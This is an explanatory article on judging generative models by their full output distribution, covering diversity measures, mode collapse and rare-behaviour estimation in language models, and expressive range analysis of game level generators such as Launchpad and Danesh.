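# Evaluating a generative model's whole output distribution rather than single samples

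## What single outputs show and what only a distribution shows

A generative model produces new items, such as sentences, pictures, computer programs or video game levels. Two runs on the same prompt (the input the model responds to) usually give two different items, so it is natural to describe the model mathematically as a probability distribution. A model's output distribution is the probabilities it assigns to all the outputs it could produce, either for one prompt or for a stated mix of prompts.

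Most evaluators give each output a per-output score, meaning a number or label that doesn't depend on any other output, and then average the scores. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that most evaluation work runs a prompt only once and treats the result as the model's behaviour.

Researchers in procedural content generation, the production of levels, maps and other game content by algorithm, met the limits of judging single outputs early. In *Evaluating content generators*, Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis imagine a designer who is impressed by five levels and ignores or regenerates the other 45. The designer learns that the generator can produce good levels, but not how often it does or how much those levels differ from one another. Since a 2010 study of a level generator called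 Launchpad, researchers in the field have charted large samples instead, and language model researchers now use related methods on text.

### Where a language model's distribution comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of those steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

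P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Sampling means drawing a token at random according to the model's next-token probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. One completed text is one draw from the output distribution.

Most systems also have a temperature setting, t, which changes the probabilities before each draw. The software raises each token's probability p to the power 1/t, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At t = 1 these stay the same, at t = 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and as t approaches zero the likelier token's probability approaches 1. In practice, even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs, because of how graphics processors batch and order their arithmetic, as Haase and colleagues note. The output distribution therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings.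 Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, stress this for diffusion language models, which start from a fully corrupted text and refine many positions at once. Changing the number of refinement steps changes the distribution even when the trained weights stay the same.

Training sets the probabilities in the first place. During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, and the result is a base model. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may simply carry on with more questions about capitals, in Lambert's illustration. Post-training covers all the training that follows:

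- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts with good answers.
- Preference training uses people's comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model and, as Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains, adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
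- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

Training methods keep changing, and according to Lambert, several recent models were each made by training a set of specialist models and then distilling them into one. Any of these stages can shift probability from some outputs to others and so change how varied the outputs are.

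### One prompt and many prompts

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measure two kinds of diversity. For per-input diversity, which is variation among outputs for the same prompt, they draw 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at temperature 1, compute a diversity score within each set of 16, and average the 500 scores. For cross-input diversity, which is variation across prompts, they keep only the first output for each prompt, pool those 500 texts and compute one score for the pool. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question, but a different answer to each question, has no per-input diversity and may have high cross-input diversity.

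There is also the matter of rewording. Someone who tries a new phrasing of a prompt and gets a different output needs to know whether the phrasing made the difference or whether a second run of the old prompt would have changed just as much. The thirteen researchers whom Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed described this as a routine difficulty. Haase and colleagues put numbers on it. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, in ten phrasings, 100 times for each combination of model and phrasing, and split up the variance in the results:

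| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeated runs, same model and phrasing | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(Interactions between model and phrasing make up most of the rest.) For the number of ideas, rerunning an unchanged prompt matters about eight times as much as rewording it, so comparing two phrasings on one output each would mostly measure noise. A single output is a much better guide to originality, though still a noisy one.

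### Three failures

Rare undesirable behaviour is something harmful or unwanted that a model produces with low but non-zero probability. Mode collapse means that a model's outputs repeat or resemble one another more often than those of a stated reference distribution, such as answers by people. (Outputs more varied than the reference are over-dispersed.) Narrowed diversity means that alignment fine-tuning, which is post-training intended to make a model helpful and safe, has left the outputs less varied than they were before it. People often use "mode collapse" to mean narrowed diversity. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, for instance, defines mode collapse as a loss of diversity after post-training such as RLHF.

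The three are worth distinguishing because a model can have any one without the others. For example, a model would show only rare misbehaviour if its answers were as varied as human writers' both before and after fine-tuning, but one in a million contained dangerous instructions.

A model's outputs can collapse without preference training, as Franca and Tong found when they tested diffusion models trained to imitate web text rather than to satisfy human raters. They used Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with other texts from the same source and reaches 1 when all the texts are identical. Real web text scored 0.050. A model called CoBit-M scored 0.545, and its score rose as the number of refinement steps increased.

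A model can lose variety without collapsing and end up closer to its reference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models on programming problems. Two programs by the same model for the same problem resembled each other less than two human solutions typically did. Fine-tuning on human solutions made the models' programs more alike, bringing their similarity closer to the human level. This was supervised imitation, not alignment training, so it does not show what RLHF does.

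### Averages and pairs

Suppose generator A produces ten different poems, each with probability 0.1, and generator B always produces the same one of those ten. A critic gives each poem 8 out of 10.

A's average score is 10 × 0.1 × 8 = 8, and B's is 1 × 8 = 8. A critic who marked a million poems from each generator would still get identical averages and identical histograms, because every poem scores 8.

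Now draw two poems independently from the same generator and ask how likely they are to be the same poem. For A the answer is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. For B it is 1. This is the collision probability: the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt coincide. (Its inverse, 10 for A and 1 for B, is an example of an effective number, the count of equally common outputs that would give the same result.)

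An average of per-output scores, Σ p(x)s(x), is linear in the probabilities because the score s(x) does not depend on the generator. Collision probability, Σ p(x)², is quadratic because it measures the chance that two independent outputs are identical.

No per-output score can solve this problem. Suppose ten collapsed generators each always produce a different one of the ten poems. Choosing one of these generators at random for each request reproduces generator A exactly, so A's average score must equal the mean of their average scores. A score that marked each collapsed generator down for lack of variety would therefore have to mark A down by the same amount. Collision probability does not average in this way. It is 1 for each collapsed generator and 0.1 for the mixture.

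Franca and Tong conclude that choosing generators by average score alone may reward collapse as well as overlook it. An average score can never exceed the score of the best output, and a generator reaches that maximum by producing the best output every time. They show that the same holds for contests in which a judge compares each output with a fixed set of opponents.

A human critic who received the same poem a hundred times would notice the repetition, but would then be judging each poem in light of the others, which is no longer per-output scoring. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) considers showing judges several samples at once but sets the idea aside as expensive. It also describes a judge who sees one sentence and must guess whether a person or a model wrote it. If the model has only one sentence, and it is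 a good one, the judge does no better than against a perfect model.

In one experiment, a model wrote headlines for news stories at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7. The results were scored on scales where 1 means no detectable defect relative to human headlines. At the lower temperature, the quality score, which uses only human ratings, rose from 0.58 to 0.92, so an evaluation based on those ratings alone would have found a large improvement. But the diversity score, which also uses the model's own probabilities, fell from 0.95 to 0.34, and the combined score fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

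Franca and Tong built a program, Periodic-400, that is roughly a real Generator B. It repeats the 400 most common tokens of a text collection in order of frequency, so every draw is the same string of gibberish. Researchers usually evaluate diffusion language models by generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the outputs are to a second, fixed language model (lower is better). Periodic-400 scored 19.6, better than the 35.3 scored by an ordinary language model trained on the same text.

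Most of the language models that Franca and Tong used as judges put Periodic-400 below every trained model, but they were reacting to the gibberish. CoBit-M is a more informative case because its texts are readable and repetitive. Nvidia's Nemotron, one of the better judges, ranked it third of twelve trained generators, while measures that compare whole collections of text put it last. Human readers of short excerpts placed it ninth, so its texts may also be somewhat weak individually. Neither Nemotron's ranking nor the human one could reflect how similar the texts are to one another.

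Rare undesirable behaviour goes undetected for a different reason, which is that evaluators sample too few outputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that an output sampled for it shows a given behaviour. An evaluator estimates this by labelling each sampled output 1 or 0 and averaging the labels. The average is a linear statistic, which is the right kind for this purpose, but evaluation sets hold only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

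Labelling more outputs one at a time will eventually find a rare behaviour, but it will never detect collapse. A diversity measure can detect collapse but is nearly useless for finding rare behaviour, because replacing one output in a million with something harmful changes the collision probability by at most about two parts in a million. Across many prompts, the risk of a rare behaviour is often concentrated in a few, and an average can conceal which ones. Evaluators then need to measure how much the probability of eliciting the behaviour varies from prompt to prompt, rather than how much the outputs vary.

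### When looking at the distribution reveals a fault

Charting or measuring a distribution exposes a fault only if the evaluation uses a statistic that depends on the distribution in the right way, enough samples, a metric that is sensitive to the fault, and a baseline.

Collapse or narrowing should be measured with a statistic that compares outputs with each other. Researchers who report generative perplexity often add a check on vocabulary, the entropy of the tokens within each text, averaged over texts. This check is easily mistaken for a measure of diversity across texts, although it only averages per-output scores. Periodic-400 got the highest value of any generator Franca and Tong tested (5.93, against 5.48 for real text) because the only text it produces uses 400 different tokens equally often.

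Long texts almost never repeat word for word, so exact collisions are often too rare to count. Skobelev and colleagues instead score the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1 and take the expected value over pairs. For Python programs, they turn each program into a tree of its grammatical parts and count the edits needed to change one tree into the other. They divide that count by the total number of parts in both trees and subtract the result from 1. Both programs must answer the same problem, because otherwise the score would partly reflect differences between the problems.

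The number of samples needed depends on the fault. Estimating a collision probability means counting matches among pairs of separate draws. If five draws contain one poem three times and two other poems once each, 6 of the 20 ordered pairs match, so the estimate is 0.3. Five draws are enough to catch generator B, since generator A would produce five identical poems only once in 10,000 tries. Reif and colleagues' interviewees often looked at five to ten outputs, which is enough to catch a fault that large but would nearly always miss a one-in-a-thousand failure. For charts of game levels, Shaker and colleagues suggest enlarging the sample until the chart stops changing.

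A metric computed over many outputs can also measure the wrong property. One of Reif and colleagues' interviewees described asking a model for stories about a boy and his pet and getting many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Comparing only the plots would show variety and miss the collapse in names. In the poem example, if all ten of A's poems are sonnets, a chart of line counts has a single spike at 14 for both generators, no matter how many poems it includes.

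A collision probability of 0.1 can be judged only against a baseline. The right value is close to 1 for a question about the capital of France and presumably far lower for a request to invent a character, which is why people find it odd that the name "Elara Voss" is so frequent in models' fiction. Human answers are one possible baseline. The training data are another. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares models' continuations of a passage with the continuations in the text they learned from. A third is the same model at an earlier stage of training. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In Skobelev and colleagues' programming test, the four models' median ratios of model similarity to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning, with the two Qwen models below 1 and two Gemma models from Google above it. Fine-tuning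 moved all four towards 1. The Qwen models therefore lost diversity compared with their earlier versions, but this counts as an improvement if the baseline is human programmers, whose solutions had been less varied than theirs.

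## Expressive range analysis of game level generators

*Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (Smith and Whitehead, 2010), a study of Launchpad, introduced expressive range analysis (ERA), which became the usual way for game researchers to chart what a generator produces. At the time, people presenting a new generator usually showed a few of its levels, sometimes with figures for how many it could make and how fast. Smith and Whitehead considered this inadequate. A generator that makes tens of thousands of levels in minutes is useless if many are effectively identical. Sample levels are more informative, but they do not easily show how the generator's range changes when its settings change.

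Smith and Whitehead had a practical use in mind. They expected designers to choose generators off the shelf one day, and a designer who wants long, straight levels for speed runs needs a different generator from one who wants intricate levels to explore. They called the style and variety of the levels a generator can make its expressive range, and they charted it in four steps:

1. Choose metrics that can score any level the generator makes.
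2. Run the generator many times and score every level.
3. Plot a two-dimensional histogram, with one metric on each axis and a colour in each cell for the number of levels with that pair of scores. Peaks are common kinds of level, and holes are kinds that the generator rarely or never makes.
4. Change the generator's settings, repeat the process and compare the charts.

Each metric scores one level at a time, so variety shows only in how the levels spread across the histogram's cells. Two levels in the same cell may be copies, or they may differ in every respect the metrics don't measure. A peak is therefore evidence that the generator often produces one style of level, but it doesn't prove that the levels repeat.

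The metrics should also measure properties that the user did not set directly. Shaker and colleagues point out that if a generator takes "difficulty" as an input, a chart with difficulty on one axis can only confirm that the generator works as intended.

### How Launchpad builds levels

Launchpad makes levels for two-dimensional platform games such as *Super Mario World*, in which the player runs and jumps from platform to platform. It starts with a rhythm, the pattern of movements that players feel in their hands, such as three short hops or three long jumps. It builds each rhythm by placing jumps and waits at particular moments over 5 to 20 seconds. A grammar, or set of replacement rules, then turns each action into geometry. A jump may become a gap, an enemy, a spring or a fall, while a wait may become a moving platform or a stomper, a hazard that the player must time a run past. A model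 of the player's movement keeps every level playable.

Each of these stretches is a rhythm group, and Launchpad joins several with small resting platforms to make a level. Grammar rules control short stretches well but not whole levels, so Launchpad generates many candidates and chooses among them with two scoring programs called critics. One measures how far a level deviates from a path the designer drew, and the other measures how far the level's mix of components differs from the mix the designer requested.

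Some of a generator's limits can be identified from its algorithm without sampling any levels. Launchpad's levels, for example, never contain branching paths, reasons to backtrack or hidden areas. Smith and Whitehead had to state these limits separately from their charts, because a chart shows that a kind of level is missing only if one of its axes measures the missing property.

### Linearity and leniency

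Smith and Whitehead scored Launchpad's levels on linearity and leniency. Linearity measures how closely the platforms follow a straight line. A program fits a line through the midpoints of the platforms by linear regression, then takes the average vertical distance between the midpoints and the line:

linearity = (1/n) · Σ |yᵢ − (a + b·xᵢ)|

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the horizontal position and height of platform i, n is the number of platforms, and a + b·x is the fitted line. The scale runs from 0 (highly linear) to 1 (highly non-linear), so the name is misleading. Launchpad's levels rarely scored above 0.7.

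An invented level has five platforms at positions 1 to 5, with heights 2, 1, 3, 3 and 6. The best-fitting line is height = position. The platforms lie 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 units from it, so the average distance is 4/5 = 0.8 before rescaling. A staircase with heights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would score 0, and so would a flat level, because the metric measures straightness and ignores slope.

Leniency measures how forgiving a level is, and this scale also runs backwards, with higher scores for harsher levels. Each component has a fixed score:

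| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Gap, enemy or fall | +1.0 |
| Spring or stomper | +0.5 |
| Moving platform | −0.5 |
| Jump with no gap | −1.0 |

Suppose the player crosses the invented level by a fall (1.0), a jump with no gap (−1.0), a jump over a gap (1.0) and a spring (0.5). The average is 0.375, so the level is somewhat unforgiving. Smith and Whitehead do not state that they average the scores, but their charts run from −1 to 1, which is consistent with averaging. They set the scores by intuition and avoided the word "difficulty", partly because difficulty depends on the order of the obstacles, whereas reordering these four components would leave the score at 0.375.

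Linearity differs from the path critic's score. Smith and Whitehead show a level that is very straight, with a linearity of 0.1, but has a very poor path score of 39.42 because the designer had drawn a path of a different shape. Neither linearity nor leniency duplicates one of Launchpad's settings, although leniency comes close because the user can choose which components are common. Smith and Whitehead did not consider the two metrics sufficient for comparing platform levels in general.

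### Findings from 10,000 levels

Smith and Whitehead charted 10,000 Launchpad levels, generated with all components equally weighted and every rhythm type in use. They found a clear bias towards linear levels and a slight bias towards unforgiving ones. The bias towards unforgiving levels probably arose because more of Launchpad's components have positive scores than negative ones, but the source of the bias towards linear levels was less obvious.

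Late in development, Launchpad's developers noticed that its levels lacked the locally repeated geometry of commercial games. They fixed this by making a component slightly more likely to recur in a rhythm group after Launchpad had chosen it. But when a jump up to a higher platform recurs several times, the platforms form a staircase that follows a straight line.

A small change at each step can have a large effect on a run of steps. Suppose there are four equally likely components. After the first choice, the chance that the next three are all the same as it is (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. If each use raised a component's chance by five percentage points, the figure would be 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 4.2%, more than twice as high. (These numbers are invented.)

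Smith and Whitehead write that without the analysis they would never have realised how far-reaching the change was. This is the study's best evidence for charting distributions, because they had been looking at individual levels all along and had noticed the lack of patterns that way. The fault was in how often the generator produced straight levels, and someone inspecting a single straight level would have no reason to object to it.

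Their explanation is an inference from how the program works. They do not report a chart with the recurrence rule switched off, which would have been the direct test. The effects of Launchpad's settings are at least consistent with it:

- **Rhythm density.** Denser rhythms, which have more actions, gave more linear levels. They made no noticeable difference to leniency.
- **Rhythm length.** Longer rhythms also gave more linear levels, and slightly more lenient ones. Smith and Whitehead suspect the recurrence rule here too. If a long rhythm group starts with a forgiving component, more of the level is likely to repeat it.
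- **Rhythm type.** Regular rhythms, with evenly spaced beats, gave the widest variation and no sharp peak, which was what Smith and Whitehead had expected of every type. Swing rhythms (a short beat followed by a long one) and random rhythms were more constraining. They may leave less time for some jumps, which rules out components such as springs that keep the player in the air for longer.

Favouring particular components changed leniency drastically, as expected, since the metric scores components. Linearity changed less. Favouring enemies and flat gaps produced mostly straight levels, while favouring springs and falls, which involve the largest changes in height, produced more uneven ones.

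These charts cover every level that Launchpad generated, but a designer who uses the critics sees only the levels that pass. Smith and Whitehead therefore filtered the 10,000 levels by critic score, and about 100 met the thresholds. When they selected for closeness to a straight path, the remaining levels were highly linear, so the range narrowed. When they selected for the right mix of components, the remaining levels still covered a good range of both linearity and leniency.

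A generator with a selection step therefore has two output distributions, one before selection and one after, and a chart of the first can misrepresent the second. How much variety selection removes depends on what the selector rewards. The evidence is coarse, since 100 levels make a sparse histogram, and the straight-path result is close to inevitable because the critic and the metric both reward straightness. The component result is more informative because it shows that the remaining levels can still vary after about 99% of a generator's output is rejected.

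### Comparing generators with each other and with human work

Smith and Whitehead could use Launchpad's charts to compare one group of settings with another, but they had no baseline of levels by human designers. *A Comparative Evaluation of Procedural Level Generators in the Mario AI Framework* (Horn, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2014) added one. It compared seven level generators for a research clone of *Super Mario Bros.* with the original game's levels on six metrics, two of them new. By then there were plenty of generators to compare, as the framework's organisers had held level generation competitions in 2010 and 2012 (*Intentional Computational Level Design*, 2019).

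Including the original levels makes it possible to check whether a generator's output is more concentrated than the levels it imitates, not just whether it is concentrated. However, they are a limited baseline because the original game has only 32 levels, too few to fill a histogram.

Six metrics are also hard to show on two-dimensional charts, because they make 15 pairs. *Expanding Expressive Range* (Summerville, 2018) proposed corner plots, which arrange all the pairs in a triangular grid, with a histogram for each metric along the diagonal. Summerville wanted evaluation to depend less on methods that invite cherry-picking, and a corner plot shows every pair at once, so an analyst has less opportunity to pick a flattering one.

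A corner plot can still miss patterns that involve three metrics. Suppose a level can have any combination of enemies, gaps and springs, but a generator makes only the four kinds with none or exactly two of these, all equally often. Every pairwise chart then shows its four combinations as equally common, even though half of the eight possible kinds of level never occur, including the level with all three.

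Summerville was especially concerned with generators that learn from existing levels. Researchers commonly said that such a generator should capture the design of the originals, but they had done little to check whether it did. Summerville proposed comparing the two sets of levels with energy distance, a single number that measures how far apart two distributions are. *Danesh* (Cook, Gow and colleagues, 2021) describes another of Summerville's proposals, which was to measure how often elements of the training levels recur in the output. This second measure would catch a generator that copied its training levels, while energy distance would not, because the copies would match the training distribution perfectly.

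### Interactive charts

Cook and colleagues built expressive range analysis into Danesh, a plugin for the Unity game engine. The user marks the function that generates content and the settings that can change, and writes metrics that score each output from 0 to 1. Danesh then generates 500 outputs by default and draws a histogram for any two metrics.

Hovering over a point on the chart shows an output with those scores. This helps with rare outputs, because an outlier may be broken or merely unusual, and someone has to look at it to find out which.

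Danesh also has a randomised version of the analysis, which generates ten times as many outputs and picks new random settings for each. An empty region on this chart suggests that no settings will produce outputs with those scores. The chart therefore gives information about the generator's possibility space (or generative space), which Guzdial, Acharya and colleagues (2020), in *Tabletop Roleplaying Games as Procedural Content Generators*, define as the theoretical space of all its possible output.

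But a region can also be empty because the sample was too small. A kind of level that turns up once in 1,000 draws has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. In a sample of 5,000, that chance falls below 1%, but it is still 61% for a kind of level that turns up once in 10,000 draws.

If the user clicks on a point in the randomised chart, Danesh switches to the settings that produced it. Cook and colleagues warn that those settings might usually produce something quite different. Danesh can instead search for settings whose average output is close to a target, first at random for five seconds and then by gradual improvement. This search ignores spread, so it may find a generator whose outputs are almost all alike or one whose outputs vary widely around that average.

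To show the effect of a single setting, Danesh generates 250 samples at each of several values and plots the average and standard deviation of a metric. One setting in a cave map generator is the chance that each square starts solid. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 changed the average density of the maps much more than raising it from 0.2 to 0.3, and raising it above 0.5 had no effect. A designer who tried only 0.6 and 0.9 would wrongly conclude that the setting does nothing.

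Designers have also used expressive range charts to reach a target rather than to find faults. In *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) mention a designer who adjusted the mechanics of the game *That's Me TV* until the chart matched his goals.

### Changes to a map and choices by users

Games often build content in stages, with each program altering the previous one's output. A chart of finished levels can't separate the effects of the stages. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (Hervé, Withington and colleagues, 2023) compares the same places before and after one stage.

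One study used maps from a competition in which each entrant's program builds a settlement on existing terrain in the game *Minecraft*. Twenty entries started from the same map. For each of a sample of places where a player could stand, the study computed the isovist, which is everything visible from that spot, and measured it with 13 metrics, such as the visible area and the variety of block types. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of metrics that capture the most variation, to reduce the 13 metrics to two combinations that accounted for about 65% of the variance.

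Each place then has two positions on a two-dimensional chart, one before building and one after, and the distance between them is the generative shift. If a place moved from (1, 2) to (4, 6), for example, its shift would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. Hervé and colleagues ranked places by shift and visited the five that had changed most.

They did this for only 2% of the places on the map, and for two of the 20 programs: the overall winner and the one with the best marks for appearance. The method picked out large, visible changes. For the second program, the places were similar to one another and less informative, perhaps because its tall buildings left few standing places in common with the original map. Combining metrics also has a drawback, since two places can shift by the same amount in the same direction for completely different reasons.

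In this first trial, generative shift analysis differed from Smith and Whitehead's method in that each point it sampled was a place within one map. Hervé and colleagues had only one settlement per program on that map, so the results show how much a program changed its surroundings and how varied those changes were, but not whether a second run would have built the same settlement.

Another extension applies ERA to tools in which a person and a generator make something together. ERA needs hundreds or thousands of outputs, too many to ask people to make. Kreminski, Karth and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces via Expressive Range Coverage Analysis*, therefore plot a few works by users over a chart of what the generator could produce alone.

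The test case was Redactionist, a program that makes poems by deleting most of the words in a text. Its rules allowed exactly 57,195 poems from one paragraph, so the researchers could chart the entire possibility space instead of estimating it from a sample. Four people made ten poems each. These poems were spread across most of the range but mostly avoided its densest parts, and they were disproportionately likely to be outliers. Individuals' poems also occupied different parts of the range, with one person taking words mainly from the start of the paragraph and another mainly from the end.

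Kreminski and colleagues suggest that the dense parts may contain many poems that people would reject. If so, a chart of the generator alone would misrepresent the tool's output in practice, much as Launchpad's unfiltered chart would mislead a designer who relies on its critics. However, the four participants were the paper's own authors and had an incentive to behave interestingly. They tried to limit the effect of this incentive by choosing the metrics after they had written the poems.

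### Filling the chart on purpose

Random sampling mostly returns whatever the generator makes most often. Quality-diversity search instead looks for good examples of as many different kinds of output as possible. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) argues that games need both quality and diversity, and attributes much of the backlash against *No Man's Sky*, a game with algorithmically generated worlds, to a lack of perceptible variety.

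The best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, uses a grid much like an ERA chart. It works as follows:

1. Generate some random levels, and score each one for quality and for the features on the axes.
2. Put each level in the cell that matches its features. If the cell already holds a level, keep whichever is better.
3. Pick stored levels at random, alter or combine them to make new ones, and score and place those in the same way.
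4. Repeat until the grid is full enough or the computing budget runs out.

Researchers have applied methods in this family to dungeons, decks for the card game *Hearthstone* and scenes for *Super Mario Bros.* The search fills in a chart as it runs, which Gravina and colleagues call online expressivity analysis. Some cells may stay empty however long the search runs. The *Mario* scenes had six yes-or-no features for the mechanics they used, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but some of these are impossible because, for example, a player can't kill an enemy without jumping.

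A filled grid shows that certain levels exist, but unlike a histogram, it doesn't show how often an ordinary run would produce them. Dice illustrate the difference. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, as Guzdial and colleagues note, players roll one 20-sided die, so the extremes are as likely as any other number. In *Apocalypse World*, they add two six-sided dice, so a 7 comes up one time in six and a 12 only one time in 36. A quality-diversity search would record one 7 and one 12, so its grid would not show that 7 is more common.

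A search aimed at an unusual region can find a rare undesirable output that thousands of random draws would miss, but assessing the risk to users still requires estimating that output's probability. The grid alone can also hide mode collapse, because a generator that makes the same level 99.9% of the time could still fill every cell if the search ran long enough.

Bazzaz and Cooper fill the cells more directly, using a constraint-based generator called Sturgeon. It learns from example levels which tiles may appear near one another, and it can also meet exact tile counts. The axes of their chart are density (the number of non-background tiles) and difficulty (the number of tiles with enemies or hazards). Since both are counts, they can have Sturgeon generate a level with, for example, 60 solid tiles and 5 hazards.

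They began with 2,302 short segments of *Super Mario Bros.* levels. At each step their program chose at random among the cells with the fewest levels and asked for a new level there. It stopped returning to a cell once the cell held ten levels or an attempt had failed. They gave each of three pattern templates 12 hours, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. The templates differ in how strictly new levels must copy the local arrangement of tiles in the examples:

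| Template | Attempts | Levels made | Failed | Timed out | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ring (strictest) | 200 | 177 | 2 | 21 | 150 seconds |
| block2 | 294 | 282 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 seconds |
| nbr-plus (loosest) | 315 | 313 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 second |

The looser templates covered more of the chart, but their levels had less structure. A constraint solver can sometimes prove that no level meets the requirements, which random sampling can never do. If the solver times out instead, such a level may or may not exist.

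Bazzaz and Cooper also ran Sturgeon without any density or difficulty targets. The random levels covered the chart very differently from the targeted ones, and each template tended to fill a different area. An analyst who had charted only the random levels could easily have mistaken the empty areas for levels Sturgeon could not make. Bazzaz and Cooper also scored how interesting each level was by adding the player's path length to the number of jumps, a rough measure that they do not treat as definitive. By this measure, it was hard to get levels that were both playable and interesting from the loosest template without targets.

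## How the choice of metrics shapes what a chart reveals

A two-dimensional histogram is a projection, because it reduces each level to two numbers. Different sets of levels can therefore produce the same histogram, just as a ball and the end of a cylinder can cast the same round shadow.

Suppose a generator makes 100 levels, one for each combination of 1 to 10 gaps and 1 to 10 enemies, and every level has exactly one route to the exit. A chart of gaps against enemies has one level in each of its 100 cells. On a chart of gaps against routes, with both axes running from 1 to 10, all the levels fall in one row, leaving 90 of the 100 cells empty. Another generator could make the same combinations of gaps and enemies with anywhere from 1 to 10 routes, and its chart of gaps against enemies would look the same as the first generator's.

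*The Right Variety* (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023) points out that researchers seldom justify their choice of axes. Most either reuse linearity and leniency from the Launchpad study or plot every pair of metrics they have. Reuse is risky because later studies have used the same names for different formulas. One computed leniency as the number of rewards minus the number of enemies, and another computed linearity from the number of paths between doors in a dungeon.

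Combining many metrics into two axes reduces how much information a chart loses, but some is still lost. The two axes that Hervé and colleagues used for *Minecraft* left out about a third of the variation in their metrics. The axes were also harder to interpret, because a position on the chart didn't correspond to a specific value of any one metric.

### What an empty cell means

Guzdial and colleagues used "generative space" and "possibility space" interchangeably, but Withington and Tokarchuk separate them. A generative space is everything one generator could produce, while the possibility space is everything any generator could produce in that domain. The distinction helps readers interpret blank parts of a chart, because a cell can be empty for three reasons.

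A cell in a chart may be empty because no generator could fill it. A level with 200 tiles can't have 150 solid tiles and 100 empty ones, so part of a chart of solid against empty tiles will always be blank. A cell may also be empty because this particular generator can't fill it. Launchpad, for example, never makes branching levels, but a human designer easily could. Or the generator can fill the cell, but the sample happened not to include a level that belongs there.

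How a designer responds to an empty cell depends on why it is empty. If no level could fill it, the designer can ignore it. If the generator can't produce levels that would fill it, and those levels are desirable, the designer may want to rewrite the generator. If the generator produces them only rarely, the designer just needs more samples. A single level from any source, including a human designer, proves that a cell can be filled, and if the generator made the level, it also proves that the generator can reach the cell. Drawing more samples can't prove that a cell is impossible to fill or that the generator can't reach it.

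In practice, nobody knows the full extent of a possibility space, which Withington and Tokarchuk consider a general weakness of expressive range analysis. For their experiment, they approximated the space by pooling the outputs of many generators.

### Ranking 153 pairs of metrics

Eighteen metrics make 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs, and so 153 possible charts. Withington and Tokarchuk proposed three criteria for choosing among them, each scored from 0 to 1 with higher scores better:

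- Fitness independence is high when good levels occur all over the chart. They divide the chart into a 20 × 20 grid, average the quality of the levels in each cell, and then average over the whole grid. Empty cells lower the score.
- Mutual independence is high when neither metric predicts the other. It equals 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two metrics put the levels in the same order, −1 when they put them in opposite orders, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.
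- Alternative metric correlation is high when the chart also reflects metrics that are not on it. For each omitted metric, they take its correlation with whichever axis it follows more closely, ignoring the sign, and then average these values.

To illustrate the last of these, suppose three omitted metrics have correlations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 with one axis and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 with the other. The score is (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 0.47.

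Mutually independent metrics are useful because two closely related metrics place every possible level in a narrow band of the chart. A generator that fills this band will look limited even if it produces every possible level.

The test used 9,015 *Mario* levels: 9,000 by nine generators and 15 from the original game. Nine of the metrics came from the arrangement of tiles, such as the number of pipes. The other nine came from a program that played each level five times, such as the number of jumps it made. The fraction of the level that the program completed served as the measure of quality. Withington and Tokarchuk ranked all 153 pairs on each criterion and averaged the three ranks. These pairs did best:

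| Pair of metrics | Fitness independence (rank) | Mutual independence (rank) | Alternative metric correlation (rank) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and player's average height | 0.496 (3) | 0.985 (3) | 0.551 (39) | 15.0 |
| Number of pipes and density | 0.365 (26) | 0.947 (20) | 0.574 (22) | 22.7 |
| Density and jumps as a share of actions | 0.456 (6) | 0.896 (29) | 0.530 (60) | 31.7 |
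| Columns with only empty tiles and player's average height | 0.396 (17) | 0.966 (12) | 0.522 (71) | 33.3 |
| Contiguity and enemy deaths | 0.334 (45) | 0.737 (54) | 0.606 (4) | 34.3 |

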